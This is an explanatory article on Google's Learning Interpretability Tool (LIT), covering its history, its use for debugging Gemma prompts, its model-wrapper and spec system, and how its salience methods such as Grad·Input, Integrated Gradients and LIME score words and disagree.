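# Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT): inspecting text classifiers and debugging Gemma prompts

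## What is LIT, and how did it come to be used with Gemma?

The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) is an open-source, browser-based program for examining how machine-learning models behave, especially models that work on text. A user loads a model and some example texts. LIT then shows the model's predictions, colours the words of a text by how much each seems to have mattered, maps the model's internal representations, and reruns the model after each edit the user makes. The People + AI Research (PAIR) and Language teams at Google Research built LIT and released it in 2020 as the Language Interpretability Tool. Since 2024, Google has also recommended it for debugging prompts, the written instructions given to generative models such as Gemma, Google's family of downloadable language models.

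In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) organised LIT's design around three questions that someone with a new model might ask: why it made a particular prediction, which inputs it handles badly, and how its output changes when the input is altered in a controlled way.

To find out why a model made a prediction, a user looks at one text at a time. *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, the announcement on Google's research blog (Wexler and Tenney, 2020), gives the example of a film review that a model had misjudged, where LIT's colouring indicated that the word "laughable" had wrongly pushed the score towards positive. To find out when a model performs poorly, a user has to look at many texts together. Tenney and colleagues wondered whether their own model, which labelled film reviews positive or negative, could handle negation. They searched the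 data for "not", found 56 sentences, and saw in LIT's metrics table that the model had got them all right. This surprised them, but they did not take it as proof, since the model could have used shortcuts to get all 56 right. This is why users also make controlled changes, altering only one word and checking whether the prediction responds as it should.

Tenney and colleagues acknowledged that many of LIT's components already existed in other tools. But they complained that some tools gave only overall accuracy figures, others explained only single examples, and moving between tools or adapting a new method from research code could take days. LIT connects these views. If a user selects a cluster of points on the map, the metrics table recalculates for those points, and if the user then edits one of the texts, the new prediction appears immediately. LIT also accepts any model that can run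 from Python, whatever software library it was built with, as long as someone writes a short "spec" describing the data the model takes and returns. Because LIT was designed for interactive use, the 2020 version could handle only about 10,000 examples at once and was of no direct use for monitoring a model during training.

### The basic terms, on one sentence

One of the 56 reviews is "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." A *classifier* is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, in this case positive or negative, usually with a probability for each label. The classifier was BERT, an older Google language model that Tenney and colleagues had trained further on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

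Before the classifier runs, software splits the sentence into *tokens*, the units of text that a model reads. A common word like "not" is typically one token, while a rarer word may be split into several. The model represents each token by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is often hundreds long. Each layer recalculates the embeddings, so the later embeddings of "ultimate" also depend on the words around it. A whole sentence can have an embedding too, and LIT plots these sentence embeddings on its map.

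The *gradient* measures how fast the model's output changes as each number in an embedding changes. If *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to "negative" and **e** is the embedding of "not", the gradient is ∂*p*/∂**e**, a list as long as **e**. A large entry, positive or negative, means that *p* is very sensitive to small changes in that number. Calculating the gradient requires access to the inside of the model, which later determined which of Google's models LIT could explain.

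*Input attribution*, also called input salience or feature attribution, covers any method that scores each part of an input for its importance to an output. Many of these methods start from gradients. Each score is a *salience score*, and the coloured text that displays them is a *salience map*. For the gangster film, the maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important.

That looks sensible, since a person would also have picked out "not", but a map can match a person's reading of a sentence without reflecting what the model used. The degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used is called its *faithfulness*. One way to check it is with a *counterfactual*, a copy of the input with a controlled change. When Tenney and colleagues deleted "not", the prediction became strongly positive, so the word did affect the model's prediction in this sentence.

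Gemma is a *generative language model* (or causal language model), which has no fixed list of labels, unlike a classifier. It takes a text, produces one more token, appends that token to the text and repeats until it produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit. A reply of 40 tokens is therefore 40 predictions, each depending on everything before it, so someone who asks why the model produced a reply has to choose which part of it they want explained.

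### From "Language" to "Learning"

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018) announced LIT's predecessor, a program for testing how a change to a datapoint would affect a prediction, or whether a model performed differently for different groups, without writing new code each time. The What-If Tool handled classification and regression (predicting a number), and it examined models only through their inputs and outputs. Wexler and Tenney judged that language models needed a more specific tool. Their outputs include generated sentences and labels on stretches of text, and the researchers who study them want to see things like attention, the weights by which a model mixes information between tokens.

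LIT's code repository dates from 28 July 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects. The paper followed in August, and the team presented LIT as a system demonstration at that year's EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing. They published the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others use and modify it freely.

The later dates come mostly from the project's mailing list, *lit-annoucements* (PAIR's spelling). Version 0.3, in April 2021, made LIT usable inside notebooks, the documents in which data scientists mix code with its results. Version 0.4, on 10 November 2021, added support for tables and images. Version 0.5, on 6 December 2022, introduced the new name. In *Releases*, the notes that accompany each version, PAIR explained that "Learning" better reflected the tool's scope now that it went beyond text. Version 0.5 also raised the number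 of examples LIT could handle to as many as 100,000.

The project has remained centred on text throughout, and its broader name slightly overstates the change. In January 2026, the team still described LIT's support for tables and images as "preliminary" on the project website, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, and still referred people with general-purpose models to the What-If Tool.

LIT 1.0 came out on 25 September 2023, after more than 250 changes to the code. It reorganised the layout and let users load new models and datasets from within the browser. The software was now fairly mature, but its salience methods were still built around explaining a classifier's label, while many people were by then using models that generated text.

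PAIR responded in 2024 by adding a module for *sequence salience* to LIT version 1.1. The module scores how much the preceding tokens influenced the tokens a model generated. A long prompt is hard to read when each token is coloured by its own score, so the module can add up the scores over words, sentences, lines or paragraphs. It first worked with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and with models from KerasNLP, a Google-backed software library. Version 1.1.1 added support for Gemma, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral, and came with a tutorial on using the module to improve prompts.

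### Gemma and the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit

Google released Gemma on 21 February 2024, the same day it published *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024). The first models came in two sizes, 2B and 7B, named for their roughly two and seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each size had a pre-trained version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. Google built Gemma from the research behind Gemini, its larger commercial model, but it released Gemma's *weights*, the parameters themselves, so that anyone who accepted the terms could run the model on their own machine.

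Google's *Gemma* announcement describes a Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, released with the models, that gave developers guidance and software. It included a method for building safety classifiers from few examples, advice on good practice, and an unnamed "model debugging tool." By July 2024, the overview of the *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit* identified LIT as the tool for investigating Gemma's behavior in response to prompts.

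Gemma suited LIT because its weights were public, and LIT's sequence salience needs a model's weights to compute gradients. Gemma's 2B version was also small enough to run on the free tier of Colab, Google's online notebook service, so developers could get salience maps for a generative model without paying for hardware.

LIT can do less with Gemini, which doesn't give it that access. In October 2024 Google extended the toolkit to language models in general and made LIT easier to run on Google Cloud. According to the notes for LIT version 1.3, dated 22 October on a SourceForge mirror (2024), people can now use LIT to "interpret" models including Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. A day later, Mullins (2024) was more specific in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*. For Hugging Face or Keras models that users host themselves, LIT's new server provides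 generation, tokenization and salience scores. For Gemini, the connection is "generation only". Users can usefully change a prompt and compare the replies, but they can't see a salience map, so "interpret" is too strong a word for what LIT does with Gemini.

### Where the project stands

LIT's development appears to have stopped or nearly stopped. The latest release is still Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, from 20 December 2024. In 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PAIR-code/lit committers* showed no commits (recorded changes to the code) in the preceding year. This count may miss unfinished work, because PAIR asks contributors to submit changes to a separate development branch.

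In March 2026, however, the repository was still public and carried no archive notice. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* still described LIT there as a research project "under active development by a small team". That description is poor evidence of current activity, since Tenney and colleagues used nearly the same words in 2020. The team is small, though. Ryan Mullins, Ian Tenney and James Wexler made about 58 per cent of the roughly 1,470 commits, which came from 39 people, so development could easily stall if a few people moved on. PAIR also states that LIT "is not an official Google product", even though it is part of Google's own toolkit.

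People still install LIT. Ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* listing recorded 6,641 downloads in one month of 2026, though such counts usually include automated installations and are a poor measure of how many people open the tool. Google was also still promoting LIT in June 2026 as a debugger for prompt engineering, on a page called *Prompt debugging with LIT* that linked to tutorials.

Google's LIT tutorials use early Gemma models. The code in *Using LIT with Gemma* loads an instruction-tuned 2B model from Gemma 1.1, and Google's step-by-step codelab loads the 2B model from the original release. Google has since released Gemma 4, which The Next Web (2026) covered on 2 April 2026. According to the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the family has five sizes, the largest with 31 billion parameters. The models accept images as well as text and can take in up to 256,000 tokens at a time, whereas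 the codelab sets its maximum length to 512.

It is unclear whether LIT works with these newer models. Mullins wrote that LIT's model server could deploy "any Hugging Face or Keras LLM". Read literally, that would cover the text side of Gemma 4, which is available through Hugging Face. But he wrote it about 17 months before Gemma 4 existed, and neither the guide nor the codelab shows LIT running with it. LIT 1.3.1 also requires a version of NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, older than 2.0, and software written for newer models may not always be compatible with that. A developer may well be able to connect LIT to a newer model with custom code, but Google's tutorials still use LIT with a 2B Gemma model from 2024.

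## How can one tool inspect any model, and what must the model supply?

A model connects to LIT through a *wrapper*, a custom Python class that passes texts to the model and returns the results in a format LIT can read. How much LIT can show depends on what the wrapper returns. Predictions alone are enough for accuracy tables and for testing edits, but most of LIT's salience maps also need numbers from inside the model.

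### The page and the server

LIT consists of a single web page and a Python server. The page, written in TypeScript (a variant of JavaScript), draws the panels and responds to clicks, while the server holds the models and datasets and does the calculations. Tenney and colleagues built the page from independent *modules*, such as the data table and the salience maps, and added shared *services* that keep track of the current model, dataset and selection. When a user makes a selection on the map, these services pass it to the metrics table, which then requests new scores from the server.

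The server is *stateless*, meaning it keeps no record of what the user has selected or which panels are open. It does cache predictions, so the model runs only once to supply both the metrics table and the confusion matrix (a grid of predicted labels against correct ones). Tenney and colleagues credit the cache with making models as large as BERT and GPT-2 usable interactively.

According to PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, LIT's "stateless" server still holds in memory the predictions and any new texts that users type, and LIT can also save them to disk. The standard server has no access controls, so anyone who can reach its address can see the data and query the models.

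The server works with five kinds of component:

- A *model* takes examples and returns predictions, through a function called `predict()`.
- A *dataset* is a list of examples.
- An *interpreter* takes a model and some examples and calculates something about them, such as a salience map.
- A *generator* is an interpreter that returns new examples, for instance copies of a review with "great" changed to "terrible".
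- A *metric* is an interpreter that returns a summary figure, such as accuracy.

These components also work without the page. In the published version of their paper, Tenney and colleagues ran LIME, one of LIT's salience methods, in four Python statements and got a list of tokens with their scores.

In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024), Tenney, Mullins and colleagues used the same architecture for generative models. They kept the TypeScript page and the Python server, which now hosted a large language model and handled three types of request.

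### How a spec works

The page and the server exchange data as JSON, a format with little more than numbers, strings and lists. In JSON, three probabilities look the same as an embedding of three numbers. PAIR's *LIT Python API* gives this ambiguity as the reason for LIT's system of types. A *spec* lists the fields in a dataset, or in a model's input or output, and the type of each.

Tenney and colleagues illustrated specs with *textual entailment*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis, and the answer is "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". PAIR's documentation works through one example from MultiNLI, a public dataset for the task:

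| Field | Type | Which spec contains it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| premise | `TextSegment` | dataset, model input | Buffet and a la carte available. |
| hypothesis | `TextSegment` | dataset, model input | It has a buffet. |
| label | `CategoryLabel`, with the three answers as its `vocab` | dataset | entailment |
| genre | `CategoryLabel` | dataset | travel |
| probas | `MulticlassPreds`, with the same `vocab` and `parent="label"` | model output | 0.967, 0.024, 0.009 |

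LIT can pair a model with a dataset if the dataset has every field in the model's input spec. This model needs only a premise and a hypothesis, so it is compatible with the dataset despite the extra fields. If the model and dataset differ only in a field's name, such as "text" in the model and "document" in the dataset, the owner can rename the field with one command.

The metrics component can now score the model without any code written for entailment. It searches the output spec for a field of type `MulticlassPreds` and finds "probas". The `vocab` gives the order of the answers, so the first and largest number, 0.967, belongs to "entailment". The component uses the `parent` attribute to find the correct answer, which is stored in the "label" field. The correct answer is also "entailment", so the component counts the prediction as right. It repeats this comparison across the dataset to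 calculate accuracy.

The "genre" field is useful even though the model never receives it. Tenney and colleagues used it to break down a BERT model's accuracy by genre, which can reveal a weakness that isn't visible in the overall accuracy.

LIT also uses specs to decide which modules to show. Each module has a function that checks whether any loaded model and dataset supply the fields it needs, and the page leaves out modules that fail this check. The entailment model above gets a confusion matrix but no map of embeddings, because its output spec has no `Embeddings` field. If the owner adds that field and has the model return the embeddings, the map appears. PAIR concedes that this can be distracting, since panels may appear, disappear or change size when a user switches between models with different specs.

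LIT can check values against a spec at start-up, using the first example in each dataset, a 5 per cent sample or every example. This optional check tests only whether a value has the declared form, so a wrong value in the right form will pass. Researchers who use the components directly in a notebook have to run the compatibility checks themselves.

### What each feature needs

PAIR calls LIT *framework-agnostic* because it works with any software library. But many of LIT's methods are not *model-agnostic*, because they need more than a model's inputs and outputs.

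PAIR's *Components and Features* reports tests of LIT with the neural network libraries TensorFlow, JAX and PyTorch, and with models that run on custom C++ code. LIT will load a C++ classifier whose wrapper returns only probabilities, just as it loads a PyTorch model, and will calculate its accuracy, but it won't provide an attention view or a gradient-based salience map. The table lists what the main features need.

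| Feature | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | Swaps chosen words in the texts | The texts only |
| Metrics | Scores predictions against correct answers | Predictions, plus correct answers in the dataset |
| LIME | Scores tokens by removing or masking some of them many times | Predictions on new texts |
| Ablation Flip | Drops tokens to try to change the prediction | Predictions on new texts |
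| Grad L2 Norm | Scores tokens by the size of their gradients | Tokens and gradients |
| Grad·Input | Scores tokens for or against the prediction | Tokens, gradients and embeddings |
| Integrated Gradients | Scores tokens using gradients from many altered inputs | The same, plus a model that accepts altered embeddings as input |
| HotFlip | Replaces as few tokens as possible to change the prediction | Predictions on new texts, gradients, and the embedding table (the embedding of every token the model has) |
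| Attention view | Shows the attention weights in each layer | Attention arrays |
| Embedding map | Plots texts by their embeddings | One embedding per text |

Some query-only methods still need a numeric output from the model. PAIR says that LIME and Ablation Flip work with any classification or regression model, and such models return a probability or a score. These methods won't work on a chatbot that returns only text unless its owner adds a way to score the replies.

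The number of salience methods therefore varies by model. PAIR's *Salience Maps for Text* uses a demonstration classifier that supports four, and notes that other models may support a different number.

Even someone who has a model's weights may not be able to inspect its internals in LIT. Owners of older TensorFlow models can export them to a format that makes the LIT wrapper much simpler, but PAIR notes that they may have to change the export code to keep the embeddings, gradients and attention accessible.

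### Who writes the gradient code

Because LIT accepts models from any library, it leaves the wrapper to calculate gradients. The owner has to write code that calculates them in the model's own library and returns them as a NumPy array, the standard Python format for grids of numbers. The array has one row per token and one column per number in the embedding, so a sentence of 12 tokens with embeddings of 768 numbers would need 9,216 gradient values.

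The owner also decides which output the gradient refers to. For a classifier, PAIR says, this is typically the score of the predicted class. If a user instead wants to know which words would have pushed a negative review towards "positive", the wrapper has to accept that label as an input and return gradients for it. A mistake here could be hard to spot because gradients for the wrong class have the same shape as gradients for the right one, so they would presumably pass LIT's validation and produce a salience map that looks normal.

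Integrated Gradients requires the most from the wrapper. It collects gradients at points along a path through embedding space, and most of those points don't correspond to any text. The wrapper therefore needs a way to feed embeddings straight into the model, skipping the step that turns tokens into embeddings. In the spec, the owner lists the same embedding field as an output and as an optional input, and LIT treats the two as the same quantity.

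Tenney and colleagues acknowledged this drawback when they compared LIT with other tools in 2020. AllenNLP Interpret explained single examples and was closely tied to AllenNLP, a library for building language-processing models. Captum was a general-purpose toolkit for PyTorch. Both connected more deeply to the model than LIT, which makes it easier to manipulate a model's parts, as Integrated Gradients requires. Tenney and colleagues argued that LIT's looser connection made many other things simpler and more portable. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a team that works with several libraries, but less so for one that uses only PyTorch and mainly wants gradient-based scores.

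Tenney and colleagues considered Errudite the tool most similar to LIT. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) argued that the common practice of sorting a small sample of a model's errors by hand can lead to biased and incomplete conclusions. Their tool instead lets users group relevant examples and test altered versions across all the validation data, the examples set aside for checking a model. It also has its own small language for describing changes to text. Tenney and colleagues claimed that LIT is more flexible because it supports a wider range of tasks and others can extend it. They supported this claim by describing LIT's features, and didn't test whether people find more errors with LIT than with Errudite.

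Owners of common models now have less work to do. PAIR supplies wrappers for models from Hugging Face's Transformers library, many of which already return the gradients and embeddings. People outside Google have written wrappers too. The *transformer_lens.lit.model module* documents the one in TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the inner workings of language models. This wrapper returns gradients, attention patterns and embeddings, and provides the embedding table that HotFlip needs. A user can load the small version of GPT-2 and wrap it for LIT with one command. By default, the wrapper sets a maximum length of 512 tokens.

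### How much data LIT can hold

Tenney and colleagues noted that offline tools, such as Google's TensorFlow Model Analysis, handle large datasets better than LIT but give only overall figures.

According to PAIR, later versions of LIT can comfortably handle between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, depending on the speed of the server and the user's computer. *Dive*, a later module that sorts examples into a grid by two chosen features and lets the user zoom in on them, can draw up to 100,000 points. PAIR's documentation lists Dive only in a demonstration that uses measurements of penguins and needs no language model.

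For text, the model is likely to be the slower part. LIT expects predictions for the whole dataset when the page loads. If a model took a twentieth of a second per text, 100,000 texts would take about 83 minutes. PAIR recommends calculating the predictions before the server starts, which shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. With more than a few thousand points, the embedding map and scatterplots may also be slow on older machines.

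Memory is another constraint because LIT keeps its models loaded to respond to new queries. Attention arrays are especially large because they contain a number for every pair of tokens. A layer with 12 attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights) produces about 3.1 million numbers for a 512-token text. An owner with too much data can load a random sample, but may miss rare errors.

### Saved predictions and remote models

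When a model can't run on demand, LIT can load a file of saved predictions and use it as a lookup table. Users can still browse the examples and see the usual charts, but if they change a word, the table has no prediction for the new text. PAIR says this rules out counterfactuals and methods such as LIME that query the model on new examples. It must also rule out Integrated Gradients and HotFlip, because both need fresh runs of the model.

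A remote model's weights and calculations stay on another machine, and the wrapper sends requests and translates the replies. Users can edit texts and get new predictions. LIME works if the replies include scores, though each explanation requires many requests. LIT has a ready-made class that sends requests in parallel, which should shorten the wait.

Gradient-based methods can work even when the model runs remotely. A team that controls both machines can have the remote one return gradients, and LIT can also connect to another LIT server. Customers of a commercial model get only what its provider returns, which for Gemini is just the generated text.

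## How does LIT score which words mattered to a prediction?

LIT has four salience methods for text classifiers: Grad L2 Norm, Grad·Input, Integrated Gradients and LIME. They measure different things, so their salience maps of the same sentence can differ, sometimes on whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

### Scores from a single gradient

Let *f* be the model's score for the class that the user wants explained, **e**ᵢ the embedding of token *i*, and **g**ᵢ the gradient ∂*f*/∂**e**ᵢ. Grad L2 Norm scores a token by the length of its gradient:

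score(*i*) = ‖**g**ᵢ‖ = √(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + … + *g*_d²)

Here *g*₁ to *g*_d are the entries of **g**ᵢ, one for each number in the embedding. The method is fast because one forward and one backward pass through the model produce the gradients for all the tokens. Squaring the entries removes their minus signs, so a score is never negative. LIT displays the scores from 0 to 1 in purple, and a dark token is one the model is sensitive to. The colour doesn't show whether the token counted for or against the class.

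*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists other ways to turn a gradient into one number. Some researchers added up the absolute values of the entries, and others took the plain average. In a plain average, entries of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel out, so a token with large gradients can score zero.

Grad·Input also uses the embedding. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the results:

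score(*i*) = **g**ᵢ · **e**ᵢ = *g*₁*e*₁ + *g*₂*e*₂ + … + *g*_d*e*_d

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this product to the debugging of linear models, where people often multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see how much that feature contributed. In a neural network, the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficient. The product estimates how far *f* would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zeros. The estimate is exact for a linear model, but its accuracy for a neural network depends on the slope staying the same all the way to zero.

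Grad·Input takes about as much compute as Grad L2 Norm, and its scores can be positive or negative. LIT colours positive scores green and negative ones red or pink. According to PAIR, removing a token with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in the class, and removing one with a negative score should raise it.

Grad L2 Norm and Grad·Input can give the same token very different scores. Suppose a token's embedding has only two numbers, (1, −1), and the gradient is (0.5, 0.5). Grad L2 Norm gives √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, while Grad·Input gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1), which is 0. Both scores are correct, but they reflect different changes to the embedding. The norm reflects how quickly the output would change if both numbers rose together. Grad·Input is 0 because, if the embedding shrank towards (0, 0), one number would fall while the other rose, and their effects would cancel.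 The Grad L2 Norm map would therefore colour this token strongly, while the Grad·Input map would leave it blank.

### Gradient saturation and Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes only very small changes, and this causes a problem that both methods share. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one number:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *f* rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for all larger *x*. The gradient at *x* = 2 is therefore 0. Grad L2 Norm gives *x* a score of 0, and so does Grad·Input, because 0 × 2 is 0. But *x* is the only input, and setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

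*Gradient saturation* can hide a word that matters to the prediction. In a text classifier, a word like "terrible" might push an internal value so far past a threshold that small changes to it make no difference. The gradient for "terrible" would then be close to zero, even if deleting the word would reverse the prediction. Irrelevant tokens can also score zero, and PAIR warns that there is no simple way to tell the two cases apart on a salience map.

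Saturation makes a salience map misleading when it affects some tokens more than others, but a confident prediction alone doesn't. Two-class models often turn a raw score into a probability *p* with a function that flattens near 0 and 1, which multiplies every token's gradient by *p*(1 − *p*). This factor falls from 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 to about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. Because it is the same for every token, the order of the tokens doesn't change, and LIT rescales the scores before colouring them.

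Integrated Gradients deals with this by measuring the gradient at many points. It starts from a *baseline*, an input meant to contain no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input. The method averages the gradients along the way and multiplies that average by the distance travelled:

score(*i*) = (**e**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ **g**ᵢ(**b** + (*k*/*m*)(**e** − **b**)), for *k* = 1 to *m*

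**b** is the baseline, *m* is the number of steps, and **g**ᵢ(…) is the token's gradient at the point in brackets. LIT's baseline is typically a list of zeros for each token, and users can set the number of steps from 5 to 100.

For the function above, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is also how much the output would fall if *x* went to 0. In a Stanford course notebook, Potts runs a similar check in code, with two inputs that should get different scores. Gradient times input gives 0 for both, while Integrated Gradients gives 0 and 1.

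The score's accuracy depends on the number of steps. With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the gradient is 1 at two of them. The average is 0.4 and the score is 0.8, which is 20 per cent too low. With 100 steps, the score is at least 0.98. With one step, the formula uses only the gradient at the real input, so with a zero baseline it is the same as Grad·Input.

Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to get within 5 per cent of the exact value, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. LIT's minimum of five therefore seems too low except for a quick first check. Each step requires another gradient calculation, so 100 steps require roughly 100 times as much computation as Grad·Input.

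Users can check whether the number of steps is high enough by adding up the scores for all the tokens. With enough steps, the total equals the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on the baseline, a property called *completeness*. If the classifier gives 0.95 to "negative" for the review and 0.5 for the baseline, the scores should total 0.45. If they don't, more steps are needed. LIT can also normalise the scores, but that option should presumably be off for this check, since normalised scores may not add up to the difference.

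Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but not how much each token gets. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. An older method from economics gives each number half, because it averages each number's effect on the output over the orders in which the two could be switched from baseline to input. They think it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. But if the second number dropped to 0, the output would fall from 1 to 0, even though Integrated Gradients gave that number a score of 0. So PAIR's reading of a score as the effect of removing the token is only a rule of thumb for Integrated Gradients too.

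The baseline is also a choice. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture, which is a valid input that most people would agree contains nothing. For text, they use all-zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any real text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the extreme case of an unimportant word. Other researchers start from the average embedding, or from the special token that stands for a hidden or unknown word. The zero baseline may be a poor choice for BERT. When Bastings and colleagues tested the methods on BERT using words they had planted in the data, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline found no more of the planted words than Grad·Input did.

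The method can still show a developer when a model relies on irrelevant words. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicted what kind of answer a question called for. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the model had treated "charles" as a sign that the answer should be yes or no.

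### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which is designed to explain any classifier. LIME imitates the classifier with a much simpler model that only has to match it on texts close to the one being explained.

LIME first makes many copies of the text and removes or masks a random selection of words in each. It runs the classifier on every copy. It then describes each copy as a row of ones and zeros, **z**, with a 1 for each word still present, and looks for the weights **w** that best predict the classifier's scores from these rows. The best weights are those that minimise

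Σ π(**z**) (*f*(**z**) − **w** · **z**)²

where the sum runs over all the copies. The factor π(**z**) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) makes similar copies count for more. *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ, the *kernel width*, sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. The weights in **w** are the salience scores. A positive weight means that the word tends to raise the score for the class when it is present.

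The two-word review "not good" shows what the fitting does. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "negative":

| Words left in the copy | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.6 |
| good | 0.1 |
| (none) | 0.5 |

If the four copies count equally and the linear model includes a constant, each word's weight is its average effect. Adding "not" raises the probability by 0.8 when "good" is present and by 0.1 when it isn't, so "not" gets 0.45. Adding "good" raises the probability by 0.3 after "not" but lowers it by 0.4 otherwise, so "good" gets −0.05. Both effects of "good" are considerable, but they nearly cancel, so a user would think the word almost irrelevant. If the kernel is so narrow that the empty copy hardly counts, the weight for "good" becomes +0.3, even though the classifier and the review haven't changed.

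Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is far from linear even near the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear model. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and reporting this to the user. Sundararajan and colleagues add that LIME's copies are not guaranteed to leave a flat region, where the classifier's prediction stays the same. For example, if a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either is enough for a negative verdict, removing only one won't change the prediction. LIME would then have to rely on copies that lose both words, which count for less because they are further from the original.

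LIME's main drawback is the time it takes to run the model so many times. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction. Explaining a prediction took less than three seconds on a laptop for a collection of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for a large image classifier. PAIR also warns that LIME can be noisy on longer texts, because there are more words to remove. Users can compensate by increasing the number of copies, but that takes longer. They can also set the kernel width, the masking token and the *seed*, the starting number for the random choices. Without a fixed seed, two runs on the same text may produce slightly different maps.

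Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It correctly labelled 94 per cent of the messages held back from training, so its accuracy did not reveal a problem. LIME showed that, for one message, the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were labelled "Atheism".

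### Choosing the class to explain

A salience map explains the score for one class at a time, and the user can choose the class. In PAIR's example, the review is "this movie was terrible!" and the target is class 0, negative, so the map shows which words support "negative". If the user selects class 1, the map shows which words would push the model towards "positive", but the prediction stays the same.

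With two classes, a map for the second class may add little. The two probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If a wrapper calculates gradients of the probabilities, switching the target class reverses the signs in Grad·Input and Integrated Gradients. It leaves the Grad L2 Norm map unchanged, because a gradient and its opposite have the same length. LIME's signs also reverse if both runs use the same altered copies of the text.

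The choice of which class to explain matters much more when there are three or more classes. If a word in the three-class entailment model has a Grad·Input score of −0.3 for "entailment" before any rescaling, its scores for the other two classes must add up to +0.3, but the "entailment" map doesn't show what each score is. The word might be pushing the model almost entirely towards "contradiction", or mostly towards "neutral". A developer who wants to know why the model chose "contradiction" over "entailment" has to look at both maps. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, has the same limitation because it explains each class separately.

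### When the maps disagree

PAIR's tutorial on salience maps checks a small film-review classifier for signs of sexism. PAIR wanted to know whether the words "actress" and "her" had contributed to the classifier's verdict on a negative review that discusses an actress's performance. PAIR set Grad·Input aside as unreliable for this type of model and compared the other three methods.

Integrated Gradients gave both words positive scores, which suggests that they made the model more confident that the review was negative. LIME gave them small negative scores, which suggests the opposite. Grad L2 Norm also gave them considerable weight, but its scores can't be negative, so it would have shaded the words the same purple if they had counted against the prediction. PAIR is therefore mistaken to count this result, alongside Integrated Gradients, as evidence that the words supported the negative prediction.

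Integrated Gradients and LIME can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Integrated Gradients measures how the model's output changes as all the word embeddings are scaled up together from zero, so it uses intermediate inputs that don't correspond to any real sentence. LIME compares copies of the text with and without "actress", averaging over copies that are missing other words too. If a word has a small effect that depends on its neighbours, it could easily score positive with one method and negative with the other. PAIR noted that other words, such as "hampered", had much more influence, and then edited the review to find out whether gender mattered.

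Bastings and colleagues used LIT to produce an even starker example from a BERT classifier of film reviews. Grad L2 Norm gave "eastwood" the highest score in its sentence, Grad·Input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good or bad reviews could find one map that supported the suspicion and another that contradicted it. PAIR advises users to look for patterns that several methods share and to treat maps as a source of hypotheses. That is sensible, but agreement between closely related methods, such as Grad·Input and Integrated Gradients, is weaker evidence than it looks.

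Comparing exact scores is harder still, because the methods divide the text differently. The gradient methods score the model's tokens, while LIME in LIT splits the text at spaces and punctuation and scores whole words. If the model's tokenizer splits "hampered" into "hamper" and "ed", the gradient methods give it two scores and LIME gives it one.

Adding the two pieces' scores is reasonable for Integrated Gradients, because its scores are shares of a total. For Grad L2 Norm there is no obvious rule. If each piece has a gradient of length 0.5, the sum is 1, the average is 0.5, and joining the two gradients into one longer vector gives a length of about 0.71. The user's choice among these could decide whether "hampered" ranks as the most important word in the sentence.

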